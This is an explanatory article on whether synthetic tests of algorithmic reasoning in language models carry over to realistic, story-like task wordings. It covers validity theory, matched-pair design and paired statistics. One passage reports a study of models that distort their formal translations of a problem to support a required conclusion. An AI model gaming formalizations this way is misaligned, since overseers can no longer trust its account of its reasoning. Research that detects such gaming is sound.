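# Do synthetic tests of algorithmic reasoning in language models carry over to realistic task descriptions?

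## What is a synthetic probe of algorithmic reasoning, and what would make it valid?

A queue is a list from which items leave in the order they arrived, like people at a ticket counter. To "enqueue" an item is to add it at the back, and to "dequeue" is to remove the item at the front. If an empty queue goes through three operations (enqueue 49, enqueue 85, dequeue), what does it contain? It contains 85, because 49 arrived first and was removed.

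A program can write such a problem by inserting random operations and numbers into a fixed text pattern (a template), then carry out the operations to get the correct answer. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer version of this problem, generated this way, in DSR-Bench, its test of how models handle data structures. A test made up of problems generated and answered this way is a synthetic probe. A probe of algorithmic reasoning tests whether a model can correctly carry out a defined step-by-step procedure, such as updating a queue or searching a graph (a network of points and links).

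A prompt is the text that a language model receives. A formal prompt, like the one above, uses the technical vocabulary of computer science or mathematics. A model can answer immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, such as "the queue holds 49, then 49 and 85, then 85." These steps are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

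A hospital that wants a model to keep its waiting list in order would like to know whether a model that gets 90% on problems with numbers like 49 and 85 will also keep track of patients. The answer depends on what the 90% measures.

### Why researchers generate problems

Much of the motivation for synthetic probes is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test problems or near copies of them. Developers train models on large parts of the public internet, so a test that anyone can download may well be included, and a model can then score highly by repeating answers. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites SciEval, a science test with both published and freshly generated questions. GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right and 26% of the generated ones.

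Using a generator to create test problems makes it very unlikely that a model is repeating answers from its training data. Ten enqueue operations, each with a whole number from 0 to 100, allow 101<sup>10</sup> choices of numbers, or about 10<sup>20</sup>. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built generators for 44 tasks and reported more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible instances for each. They calculated that a given test problem has less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing word for word in any training set of practical size.

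New numbers don't change the type of problem, though. Srivastava and colleagues limit their guarantee to exact copies, and they count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. Fodor argues that models can instead pick up the form and structure of a type of question. Who is right depends on what the model has learned. A rule that works for every sequence of queue operations is the algorithm. But the rule "answer with the last number in the prompt" also gives 85 for the problem above, and it fails when a second dequeue empties the queue. Template recall means reproducing a solution pattern from training instead of working from the stated problem, and random numbers alone do not prevent it.

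Generators also let researchers adjust difficulty, which matters because accuracy on a procedure depends on its length. If a model makes errors independently and with the same probability at every operation, 90% accuracy on sequences of ten operations implies about 99% accuracy per operation, and only 73% (0.9<sup>3</sup>) on sequences of thirty. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without the sequence length. Very long problems can also exceed a model's output limit. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves for n disks. Srivastava and colleagues estimate 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, so eight disks need about 3,060 tokens and ten need about 12,276. They exclude problems whose solutions would not fit within the limit, because failure there would reflect the limit and not the model's reasoning.

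Answers are easy to mark because the program that writes a problem can usually solve it too. For problems with several correct answers, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, the BeyondBench software lists every solution and accepts any of them.

Finally, a generated problem can isolate one skill. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that problems from programming-contest websites often require several algorithms, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model lacks. The queue problem involves one data structure and two operations, and a prompt can explain all of this in a sentence, so differences in background knowledge should have little effect.

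### Two designs: CLRS-Text and AlgBench

Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*, wrote a problem generator for each of thirty algorithms from a standard university textbook. One of the algorithms is insertion sort, which orders a list by moving one number at a time into its place. The prompt names the algorithm and gives a list, say 5 2 4 3 1. The model has to write the list after each step (2 5 4 3 1, then 2 4 5 3 1, then 2 3 4 5 1) and finish with 1 2 3 4 5.

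Only that final list counts towards the score, and it has to match the correct one exactly. A model could therefore sort by some other method, write wrong intermediate steps and still get full marks. Markeeva and colleagues drew new problems for every evaluation and switched off code tools. They trained two versions of Gemma 2B, a small model, on the thirty tasks, and both did better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model without that training. But the trained models did very poorly on problems larger than those they had trained on. The models date from 2024 and their scores are out of date, but the design is still a clear example of a synthetic probe.

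AlgBench contains more than 3,000 problems covering 27 algorithms. It is not strictly a synthetic probe, because experienced contest programmers wrote its original problems by hand instead of using a random generator. The prompts forbid code and name the algorithm to use. One sample question describes eight students of different heights lining up in three rows for a photograph, and asks how many arrangements satisfy a set of rules about who may stand where. The prompt tells the model to use linear dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored solutions to smaller problems, so the model does not have to work out from the story which method applies.

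Scores vary widely by type of algorithm. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model released in December 2025, scored 92% on a group that includes recursion and simple search, and 49% on a group made up largely of dynamic programming. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 90% and 45%. These scores are generous because Sun and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of several attempts gives the right answer. They also found in the errors that models sometimes set up a correct method and then abandoned it halfway to look for a better one. A single overall score would not show that such a model can choose an algorithm but fail to carry it through.

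### From a score to a claim about real use

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 generated queue problems correctly and somebody concludes that it can manage a waiting list. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats such a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs an assumption. The chain leads from the test data to similar data, then to other tests, to the concept as a whole, and finally to a decision.

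The 100 problems have to represent everything the generator could have produced. If they are drawn at random, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the model's accuracy on the generator's problems probably lies between 84% and 96%. The correct answers also have to come from carrying out the procedure, and the last-number rule shows how that assumption can fail on short sequences. Finally, the accuracy has to hold for formal queue problems that this generator never produces, such as those with longer sequences or a different notation. The accuracy of the 2024 Gemma models did not carry over to different problem sizes.

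If all of that holds, it supports the narrow claim that the model executes this procedure when given a formal prompt. The broad claim is that the model has the skill however the task is described. A receptionist might write, "Mrs Okafor came in, then Mr Lind, and the doctor has just called the first of them through. Who is still waiting?" This is the queue problem with people in place of numbers, but the note doesn't use the word "queue" or name any operation. The model must first work out from the text which objects, relations and operations the problem contains (the recovery step), and then carry out the procedure (the execution step). The writer of a formal prompt has already done almost all of the recovery, so we learn almost nothing about the model's ability to do it from a score of 90% on such prompts.

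The last assumption is that nothing else about the job makes much difference in actual use. In a hospital, notes leave things out and patients give up and go home. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists such complications among the reasons benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) can overestimate what a model will do. It adds that benchmarks can also underestimate it, for instance because a person can remove an obstacle unrelated to the task. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5's overall accuracy on their problems declined by 16.81% without tools. A hospital would probably allow a model to use code, so a probe that forbids it can produce results that are too low, even though other simplifications can make them too high.

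### Kinds of validity

Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of people. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so a tester needs other grounds for saying that a questionnaire measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait that its makers say it measures. A committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 introduced the term, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of it.

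They imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The number needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, so the ambition reading looks weak. The same distinction applies to the queue probe. "This model solves 90% of the generated problems" needs no interpretation, like the prediction of sweating, but "This model is good at algorithmic reasoning" needs further evidence, because the model could also succeed through template recall or familiarity with the word "dequeue".

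Evidence of validity comes in several kinds. The weakest is face validity, which is only whether the test looks right. Any programmer will agree that the queue problem looks like a test of queues, but it looks that way whether the model runs the procedure or repeats the last number. Content validity is whether the problems represent all the important parts of the ability. Cronbach and Meehl describe it as defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. A queue probe that stops at three operations, or never dequeues from an empty queue, leaves out part of what handling a queue involves.

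A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. For example, models that do well on queues should also do well on stacks, where the last item in is the first out, but their queue scores should correlate less with their scores on a quiz about European capitals.

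That second condition is hard to meet. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138), mainly because benchmarks marked by another language model formed a group of their own. So if a queue probe and a stack probe agree, general model quality or the shared format may be the cause, and a fair check would include a companion test that is marked differently. Researchers have also begun to quantify validity with statistical models, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

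Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict performance on the outcome of interest. To establish it for the queue probe, researchers would compare a range of models' scores on the generated problems with how well the same models keep a clinic's waiting list from the receptionist's real notes. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something useful. A hospital could likewise rely on a queue probe that predicts well, even if nobody understands why. It would have less reason to do so if the notes changed, because a correlation found in one clinic may not hold in another. A poor correlation would show little by itself. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests meant to measure one construct disagree, either test may be flawed, or the two may not measure the same construct.

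### How benchmark papers treat validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the people who build benchmarks check any of this. It started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each of the 445, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark claims to measure, where its problems came from, how its makers score answers and what they conclude.

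Most papers (78.2%) define the ability they aim to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% use only constructed tasks, and 81.3% use exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of the score. Only 16.0% of the papers compare results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half (53.4%) offer any evidence of construct validity, a lenient count that includes authors who merely suggest that their design captures what users want. The most relevant finding for synthetic probes is that 31.2% of papers compare their results with a more realistic setting.

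The percentages are rough. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own. Still, coding errors would have to be enormous for a practice recorded at 31% to actually be common.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative problems, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors and justify the claim to validity. Synthetic probes do well on some of these almost by design, and the review mentions generated tasks as a way to keep benchmarks current. They do worse on representative problems and on justifying validity, because a generator samples evenly from its own templates, which may look nothing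 like the situations where the skill matters.

The review uses GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic word problems, as a worked example. GSM8K's makers say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend assessing how much each contributes. For the queue, that would mean measuring recovery and execution separately.

### Can a benchmark score support a claim about real tasks?

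Fodor thinks that a benchmark score can rarely show how capable a model is more generally. One reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers compete on benchmark scores and tune their models to raise them, so the scores rise faster than the underlying ability. Another reason is that a task that requires intelligence from a person may not require it from a machine. Fodor's examples include search and sorting algorithms, which ordinary programs have executed for decades. This concern applies directly to synthetic probes. A person who can simulate a queue of thirty operations without error is probably careful at other tasks too, but nobody has established that this is true of language models.

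Fodor's third argument is that models learn surface regularities instead of the structure of a problem. In one of the experiments behind it, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, on logical deduction problems. It reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems from the same sampling program. When they drew problems from the same space with a different sampling program, accuracy fell, to near chance on the harder ones. The model had learned statistical traces of the generator. BERT is tiny by present standards, and Fodor's extension of the point to reasoning models was mostly a prediction, made in February 2025, when Fodor said no significant evaluations of them had appeared. But the experiment does show that problems from a single generator can share a flaw that testing on more of them won't reveal.

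The best reply is evidence that benchmark scores correlate with scores on tasks that look much more like work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations from a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, all with results on the twelve benchmarks under study. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. The four work-like tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. *CivWorldBench* (2026) compared scores in its simulated worlds with scores on three tests of real-world forecasting and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison covered only four to six models.

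This is enough to reject the strongest reading of Fodor, that a benchmark score carries no information about anything outside the benchmark, but it doesn't show that any particular probe is valid. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and in Zhu's data release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main common factor, so two tests can correlate without measuring the same specific skill. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) includes controls for general ability and finds that commonsense benchmarks predict performance on related practical language tasks unevenly. Pooling many tests doesn't make up for their lack of realism, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges about its own scale.

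A correlation across models also reflects their order, not how high they score. If three models scored 95%, 90% and 85% on formal queue problems, and 60%, 50% and 40% on the receptionist's notes, the correlation would be 1 even though the best model got four in ten notes wrong.

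## How can the wording of a problem be changed while the problem stays the same?

Suppose a model scores 95% on generated queue problems and 60% on a receptionist's notes. It may be poor at reading notes, but the notes may also have described longer queues. We can't tell from these scores, because they come from different problems. A researcher can isolate the effect of wording by giving the same model a matched pair, which is two wordings of one problem instance that have the same correct answer after the names are translated.

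In a small example, a graph has five nodes (points), numbered 1 to 5, and five edges (links): 1–2, 2–3, 3–5, 1–4 and 4–5. The formal prompt is a list of these nodes and edges followed by "Use breadth-first search to find the shortest path from node 1 to node 5." Breadth-first search visits every node one edge away from the start, then every node two edges away, and so on. It reaches node 5 through node 4, so the answer is 1, 4, 5. The other route, 1, 2, 3, 5, is one edge longer.

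In the realistic variant, the nodes are towns called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dene and Elm, and the edges are roads. Somebody wants to drive from Alder to Elm by as few roads as possible, and the answer is Alder, Dene, Elm. The marking program converts the towns back into 1, 4, 5 using a dictionary in which 1 is Alder, 2 is Birch and so on. If a model solves the formal version and fails on the realistic one, a harder graph can't be the reason, because both have the same graph. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on the formal prompts minus the accuracy on their realistic variants, measured over many such pairs.

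### What has to stay fixed

The two wordings must share the instance, its size, the rules and the form of the answer, not just the answer itself. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems as stories, and in one set they hid some of the numbers. For example, instead of giving the number of lights on a panel as 25, a story might give the number of different pairs they form, which is 300. The answer doesn't change, because 25 × 24 / 2 = 300, but the model has an extra equation to solve. Cao and colleagues rightly report this set separately from their plain stories, because a drop in accuracy on it mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the extra work.

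The form of the requested answer can affect how well a model does. In *ReCogLab*, Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) generated graph problems about who is friends with whom. Some prompts asked for the number of links in the shortest chain of friends between two people, and others asked for the whole chain. Anyone who can list the chain can count its links, yet Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and one Mixtral model (all from 2024) did better when they had to list it. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out a longer answer helped. It would therefore be unfair to compare a formal prompt that asks for a number with a story that asks for a route.

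Rewording a problem can also unintentionally change its length and the order of its facts. Stories are longer than formal prompts. Liu and colleagues lengthened their prompts by adding more people to the network, irrelevant sentences about the people already in it, and lines from old novels. Adding people lowered accuracy by far the most, but the irrelevant text lowered it too. One way to limit this effect is to keep the lengths close, as Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) did in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* for their everyday versions of optimisation problems. The order of the facts can also affect accuracy. When Liu and colleagues shuffled a chain of comparisons (A is older than B, B is older than C) so that neighbouring sentences no longer shared a name, nearly all the models they tested did worse.

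Replacing numbers with names can make a problem harder. Many graph procedures need a rule for breaking ties, such as "visit the lower-numbered node first", and when the nodes are named after towns or planets, the rule becomes alphabetical order. He and colleagues point out that putting "Kelvin" before "Krypton" can be harder for a model than comparing two small integers.

Rewording a graph problem as a story can make it ambiguous. "Shortest path" has one meaning in a graph whose edges have no lengths, but the shortest route from Alder to Elm could be the one with the fewest miles. It may also be unclear whether the story mentions every road. A question from the model about other roads would then be reasonable, but it will get no marks.

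### Five ways to reword the same problem

The mildest change is to rename the symbols. Nodes 1 to 5 become K, T, B, M and R, the terms "graph" and "breadth-first search" stay in the prompt, and the answer is K, M, R. Renaming can still affect accuracy if the new names mean something. In comparison problems, Liu and colleagues measured higher accuracy on statements that agree with common knowledge (whales are larger than minnows) than on statements that contradict it. Accuracy with random strings of characters fell in between.

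Changing the setting alters the wording a little more. The prompt now describes five towns joined by the roads Alder–Birch, Birch–Cedar, Cedar–Elm, Alder–Dene and Dene–Elm, and the model has to find the route with the fewest roads by breadth-first search. The vocabulary is new, but the prompt still contains the full edge list, so a model could copy it out and proceed as before.

A narrative breaks up the list: "Priya is in Alder and her sister lives in Elm. You can drive from Alder to Birch and from there to Cedar, which has a road to Elm. Another road leaves Alder for Dene, and people in Dene can drive straight to Elm. There are no other roads, and all of them carry traffic both ways." The recovery step starts to take real effort here, because the second sentence contains three edges and "from there" has to be traced back to Birch.

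The writer can also add irrelevant facts, such as that Birch has a market on Tuesdays. They have to be careful, because a fact that looks irrelevant may affect the answer. If the problem says that the road to Dene floods in spring, a sensible driver might go through Birch, and the intended answer is no longer clearly correct.

The largest change in wording is to leave the method unnamed. The prompt omits "breadth-first search" and "fewest roads" and says only that every road has the same toll and asks which way Priya should go to pay as little as possible. The model has to infer that the cheapest trip is the one with the fewest roads, and that this is a shortest-path problem.

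Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticise graph benchmarks in *GraphCogent* because the usual query specifies the algorithm in a single sentence, while a real request requires somebody to interpret what the person wants. They also object to the use of randomly generated graphs and plain edge lists. Their own benchmark, Graph4real, takes its graphs from web, transport, social and citation data and builds 4,200 questions around scenarios such as travel planning. Their criticism seems right about many prompts, including the formal one above. But they didn't compare the same questions with and without the algorithm named, so their results don't show how much naming it improves accuracy.

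In a small trial, He and colleagues removed names from their prompts and had models choose between breadth-first search and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. For shortest paths, OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) chose breadth-first search ten times out of ten, and GPT-4.1, from the same month, scored 9.5 out of ten. GPT-4.1 had more trouble deciding whether to build a special search structure for a single lookup among 40 to 60 points. It picked a plain list only six times in ten, though the list is the better choice because building the structure takes more time than it saves. The models were choosing between two given options, which is much easier than thinking of a method themselves.

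A problem can have some of these changes without the others. For example, the AlgBench problem about students lining up for a photograph was written as a story but still told the model to use dynamic programming. A researcher who changes the names, setting, style and mention of a method all at once can't tell which change caused a gap in scores, so it is better to add them one at a time.

### Changing a rule makes a different problem

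If we change one word of the formal prompt so that it asks for the longest path that visits no node twice, the answer becomes 1, 2, 3, 5. (We also have to remove the reference to breadth-first search, which doesn't find longest paths.) This changes the text far less than Priya's story did, but it makes a new problem, so the two prompts are not a matched pair.

Rule changes also show whether a model follows the stated problem or a familiar one that resembles it. He and colleagues changed the tie-breaking rule for a k-d heap, a structure that keeps points with several coordinates in priority order. The usual rule compares the coordinates one by one, while the new rule compared the points' distances from the origin. The score of o4-mini fell by more than 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model kept applying the usual rule despite the instructions. In a more recent example, *The Riddle Riddle*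 (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off, and concluded that the models respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires.

Some researchers build pairs of problems by changing the rules. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) uses logic formulas that differ by a minimal edit to their constraints and gives credit for getting both right. With 25 or more variables, models without reasoning training mostly scored below 0.2 on this joint measure, although their ordinary accuracy stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing. Such pairs test whether a model responds to a change that matters, which is a different ability from ignoring a superficial change, such as whether a node is called Alder or node 1. A model can have one ability without the other, so averaging the two kinds of result would hide which one it lacks.

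### Checking that the two wordings match

The simplest check is to have people read the stories. Three annotators reviewed the prompts of He and colleagues for clarity. Cao and colleagues had three experts each take a story, write down the abstract problem it seemed to contain and compare this with the original. This is a good check because it repeats the recovery step by hand. The experts also tried each story on Gemini and GPT-5 and looked for ambiguity whenever one of these models failed. This finds bad stories, but it may also inflate GPT-5's scores, because Cao and colleagues then evaluated it on the same stories.

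Rewording can change a problem in ways that even careful readers miss. One problem in *From Abstract to Contextual* is to count the ordered triples of positive integers, none greater than 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, and give the remainder when this count is divided by 1,000. In the printed version with hidden numbers, the integers are the step counts of three drones, and they "must remain below a certain threshold", which the reader can work out to be 729. Read literally, this excludes 729 itself, which lowers the count from 885,735 to 873,422. A model that followed the wording exactly would answer 422 instead of 735 and be marked wrong.

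Solvers, which are programs that check logical constraints, can catch some errors that readers miss. In *X-RAY*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) translate each problem into code for solvers and record which variable in the code stands for each quantity in the text. They run the code on randomised values and, where they can, compare the results of two solvers. The solver guarantees the answer only to the coded problem, so they rely on another language model to check that the text expresses the same problem. In the drone example, a solver would have revealed the discrepancy only if somebody had coded "below" faithfully.

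A story can be equivalent to the original problem and still be unusual, so it helps to write several. He et al. use five phrasings for the problem statement in their stories and thirty for the operations. They also paraphrased some of their formal prompts. Most scores hardly moved, but o4-mini's score on priority queues (queues in which urgent items go first) fell from 0.99 to 0.84, even though both wordings were formal. Cao et al. wrote three sets of stories for the same thirty problems. GPT-4.1-mini scored 26.7% on the first set and averaged 34.4% over all three, so using only the first set would have overstated how much the stories lowered its score.

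### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 instances in formal wording and 70 of the same 100 in realistic wording. Because each instance appears in both wordings, the paired results contain more information than the two totals. A standard test for two proportions, which assumes 200 unrelated problems, would give a p-value of about 0.10 (the probability of a difference at least this large if neither wording were harder).

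McNemar's test compares a model's results on two wordings of the same problems. It ignores instances that the model gets right in both wordings or wrong in both, because they don't show which wording is harder. It counts the pairs in which only the formal prompt succeeded (b) and the pairs in which only the realistic variant did (c). If wording made no difference, these discordant pairs should split about evenly. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and values above 3.84 give a p-value below 0.05. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the test this way to 164 programming problems, each presented under every prompt condition.

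The same ten-point gap can come from quite different sets of pairs:

| Outcome for each of 100 instances | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 65 | 50 |
| Right only in the formal prompt (b) | 15 | 30 |
| Right only in the realistic variant (c) | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 15 | 0 |
| McNemar's statistic | 100 / 20 = 5.0 | 100 / 50 = 2.0 |
| p-value | about 0.025 | about 0.16 |

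Model A does worse on realistic wording fairly consistently. Model B's answers change in half the pairs, but in both directions, and a 30–20 split could easily be luck. A model that samples its answers at random will change some of them even when it gets the same prompt twice, so it helps to run the formal prompts again and count how many answers change.

The formula is an approximation and works poorly when there are few discordant pairs. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare methods of detecting AI-written text, switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25. Model A has 20. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, a split of 15–5 or worse in either direction would occur about 4.1% of the time. This is still below 0.05, but by a smaller margin than the approximation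 gave.

Pairing reduces the number of questions a study needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models two at a time on shared questions and found that the sample size from the unpaired formula was typically 2.15 times that from the paired one. Under the paired formula, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap at the 0.05 level needs about 150 instances if answers are as stable as Model A's, and about 385 if they are as unstable as Model B's. Many benchmarks have far fewer instances per task.

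Both figures assume independent instances. A hundred problems written into one story about a ticket counter are not independent, because a confusing sentence in the story affects all of them. When Kotawala adjusted for similarity among questions on the same subject, the number of neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard with too little data to separate them rose from four of nine to six. Results from stories that share a template need the same adjustment.

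### Splitting the gap into recovery and execution

Once a gap is established, one would like to know what it consists of. If a realistic problem takes recovery and then execution, as He and colleagues describe it, and both steps have to succeed, then

realistic accuracy = P(recovery) × P(execution given recovery).

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on formal prompts and 72% accurate on their realistic variants. If formal prompts need no recovery, the 90% measures execution alone. If execution is just as reliable once the model has recovered the problem from a story, then 0.72 = P(recovery) × 0.90, and recovery succeeds 80% of the time.

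The 80% estimate depends on both assumptions. If the model misreads one formal prompt in twenty, execution accuracy would be 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and the rate of recovery from the story would be 0.76. If instead the length of the story distracts the model during execution and lowers its accuracy there to 0.80, recovery would be 0.90, and half of the apparent reading problem would be an execution problem.

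The formula also leaves out lucky answers. If a model overlooks the road from Birch to Cedar, it has recovered the wrong map, but it will still correctly send Priya through Dene. It could even miss all three roads on the longer route and answer correctly. The complete formula adds a second term for correct answers after failed recovery, P(no recovery) × P(correct given no recovery), which can be large for problems like this one.

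It is better to measure recovery than to infer it. One way is to ask the model only for the structure, such as a list of the roads, and not for a solution. Cao and colleagues did this with their stories, and another model judged whether each reply matched the original problem. We can check the formula against their figures for GPT-5 (August 2025) on thirty problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. GPT-5 solved 90.0% of the original problems and an average of 81.7% across the two kinds of story. It stated the underlying problem correctly 85.0% of the time, and when it did, it reached the right answer 84.2% of the time. The product is 71.6%, ten points below its actual accuracy on the stories. The other ten points are correct answers to stories whose mathematics GPT-5 was judged to have misstated when asked for it separately. Some of these may be errors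 by the judging model, which agreed with people in just over 90% of cases, and some may be harmless slips like the overlooked road. The simple division (81.7 / 90.0) would have put recovery at 91%, compared with 85% when measured directly.

Another weakness of asking for the structure is that a model may decide on an answer first and then write a structure to support it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looks for this in 303 logic problems. In some runs, a model has to translate the text into formal logic and prove the conclusion true, then translate it again and prove the conclusion false. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs, so if both succeed, at least one translation was distorted to support the required conclusion.

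Another way is to have the model write a program that a computer then runs. He and colleagues tried this on graph problems they had written as stories about planets and tunnels. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) each got 1% right when they answered directly. Running their programs raised GPT-4.1's score to 86% but Claude's only to 23%. GPT-4.1 could evidently find the tunnels in the text, and its direct answers failed at a later stage. Poor programming is an unlikely explanation for Claude's low score, since its programs solved at least 89% of the problems on each of six formally described structures. He and colleagues found that programs for the stories often looked for one fixed phrase and missed tunnels described in other words. The direct scores alone would have suggested that both models failed for the same reason.

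The method depends on the model writing a program when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 43% of cases and was right in 56% of those, so it scored 24% in this condition.

One could also test execution directly by giving the model the correct structure. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with school arithmetic. If Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, a model may have to give the amount, write only the expression 12 × (50/60), or calculate the value of that expression when given it. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, answering without a chain of thought, were better at writing the expression than at calculating it. Allowing a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on the calculation, but only 6.7 points on writing the expression with letters in place of numbers.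 These models failed on word problems mostly because they got the arithmetic wrong. Cao and colleagues found the reverse on their much harder stories, where about 80% of the errors by three reasoning models came from setting up the wrong problem.

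## Are optimisation problems harder for models when described as everyday problems?

Breadth-first search quickly finds the route with the fewest roads, even on a very large map. For some problems that sound just as simple, no comparably fast method is known. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. With nine cities there are 20,160 possible trips, and with twenty there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

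The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving every problem in NP. Nobody knows a quick way of solving any NP-hard problem.

People face optimisation problems when they plan a holiday or seat guests at a dinner, and they describe them in their own words. Textbooks describe the same problems in standard terms, with worked solutions that models have probably seen many times in training. Duchnowski and colleagues built a dataset called EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems) to test whether models do better with the textbook wording.

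### Three problems and their everyday versions

EHOP uses the travelling salesman, graph colouring and knapsack problems. In graph colouring, the aim is to colour the nodes of a graph with as few colours as possible while giving linked nodes different colours. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

Each problem has a formal textbook version and three realistic everyday versions. In one colouring story, a teacher divides students into as few groups as possible without putting two friends together. In one knapsack story, a lemonade stand owner has a limited amount to sell, and each customer offers a fixed sum for a fixed quantity. One travelling salesman story is about seating delegates at a round table at the United Nations. Each pair of delegates has a tension score, and the total tension between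 neighbours should be as low as possible.

These rewordings are mild. The stories still give each friendship or offer its own sentence, identify people by number and require a list of numbers as the answer. A model has to match friendships to links and groups to colours, but it doesn't have to extract the data from a narrative.

### How the inverted versions keep the same answer

Duchnowski and colleagues also wrote inverted versions, which change a rule and adjust the data so that the best answer stays the same. Suppose a bag holds 7 kg and there are three items: A (3 kg, €4), B (4 kg, €5) and C (5 kg, €7). The best choice is A and B, which together weigh 7 kg and are worth €9, because packing C leaves no room for either of the others.

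The goal of the inverted problem is to find the least valuable set that weighs at least the total weight minus the capacity, or 12 − 7 = 5 kg. C alone is heavy enough and is worth €7. Every other set that is heavy enough is worth more, so the answer is C, the item left out of the bag before. For any knapsack, the answer to the inverted problem is the set of items left out, because those items meet the minimum weight whenever the packed ones fit, and they are worth least when the packed ones are worth most.

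For graph colouring, the inverted version uses the complement graph, which links exactly the pairs that the original doesn't. The new rule is that *unlinked* nodes must have different colours. Suppose students 1 and 2 are each friends with 3 and 4, and there are no other friendships. A teacher who separates friends will put 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other. In the complement, the only friendships are 1–2 and 3–4, and only friends may share a group, so the groups are the same.

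In the inverted travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the longest trip. Inversion replaces each distance d with m − d + s, where m is the largest distance in the instance and s is a small random whole number. A trip through n cities has n legs, so a trip of length L now has length n(m + s) − L, and the shortest trip becomes the longest. In one four-city example from EHOP, m is 15 and s is 4. The three possible trips measure 30, 40 and 48 miles before inversion and 46, 36 and 28 miles after it.

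### How much accuracy did the stories cost?

The main part of EHOP has 150 random instances of each problem, 25 at each of six sizes. Graphs have four to nine nodes, trips have four to nine cities, and knapsack problems have four to 24 items. Only optimal answers count as correct, so a valid but suboptimal answer scores the same as an invalid one.

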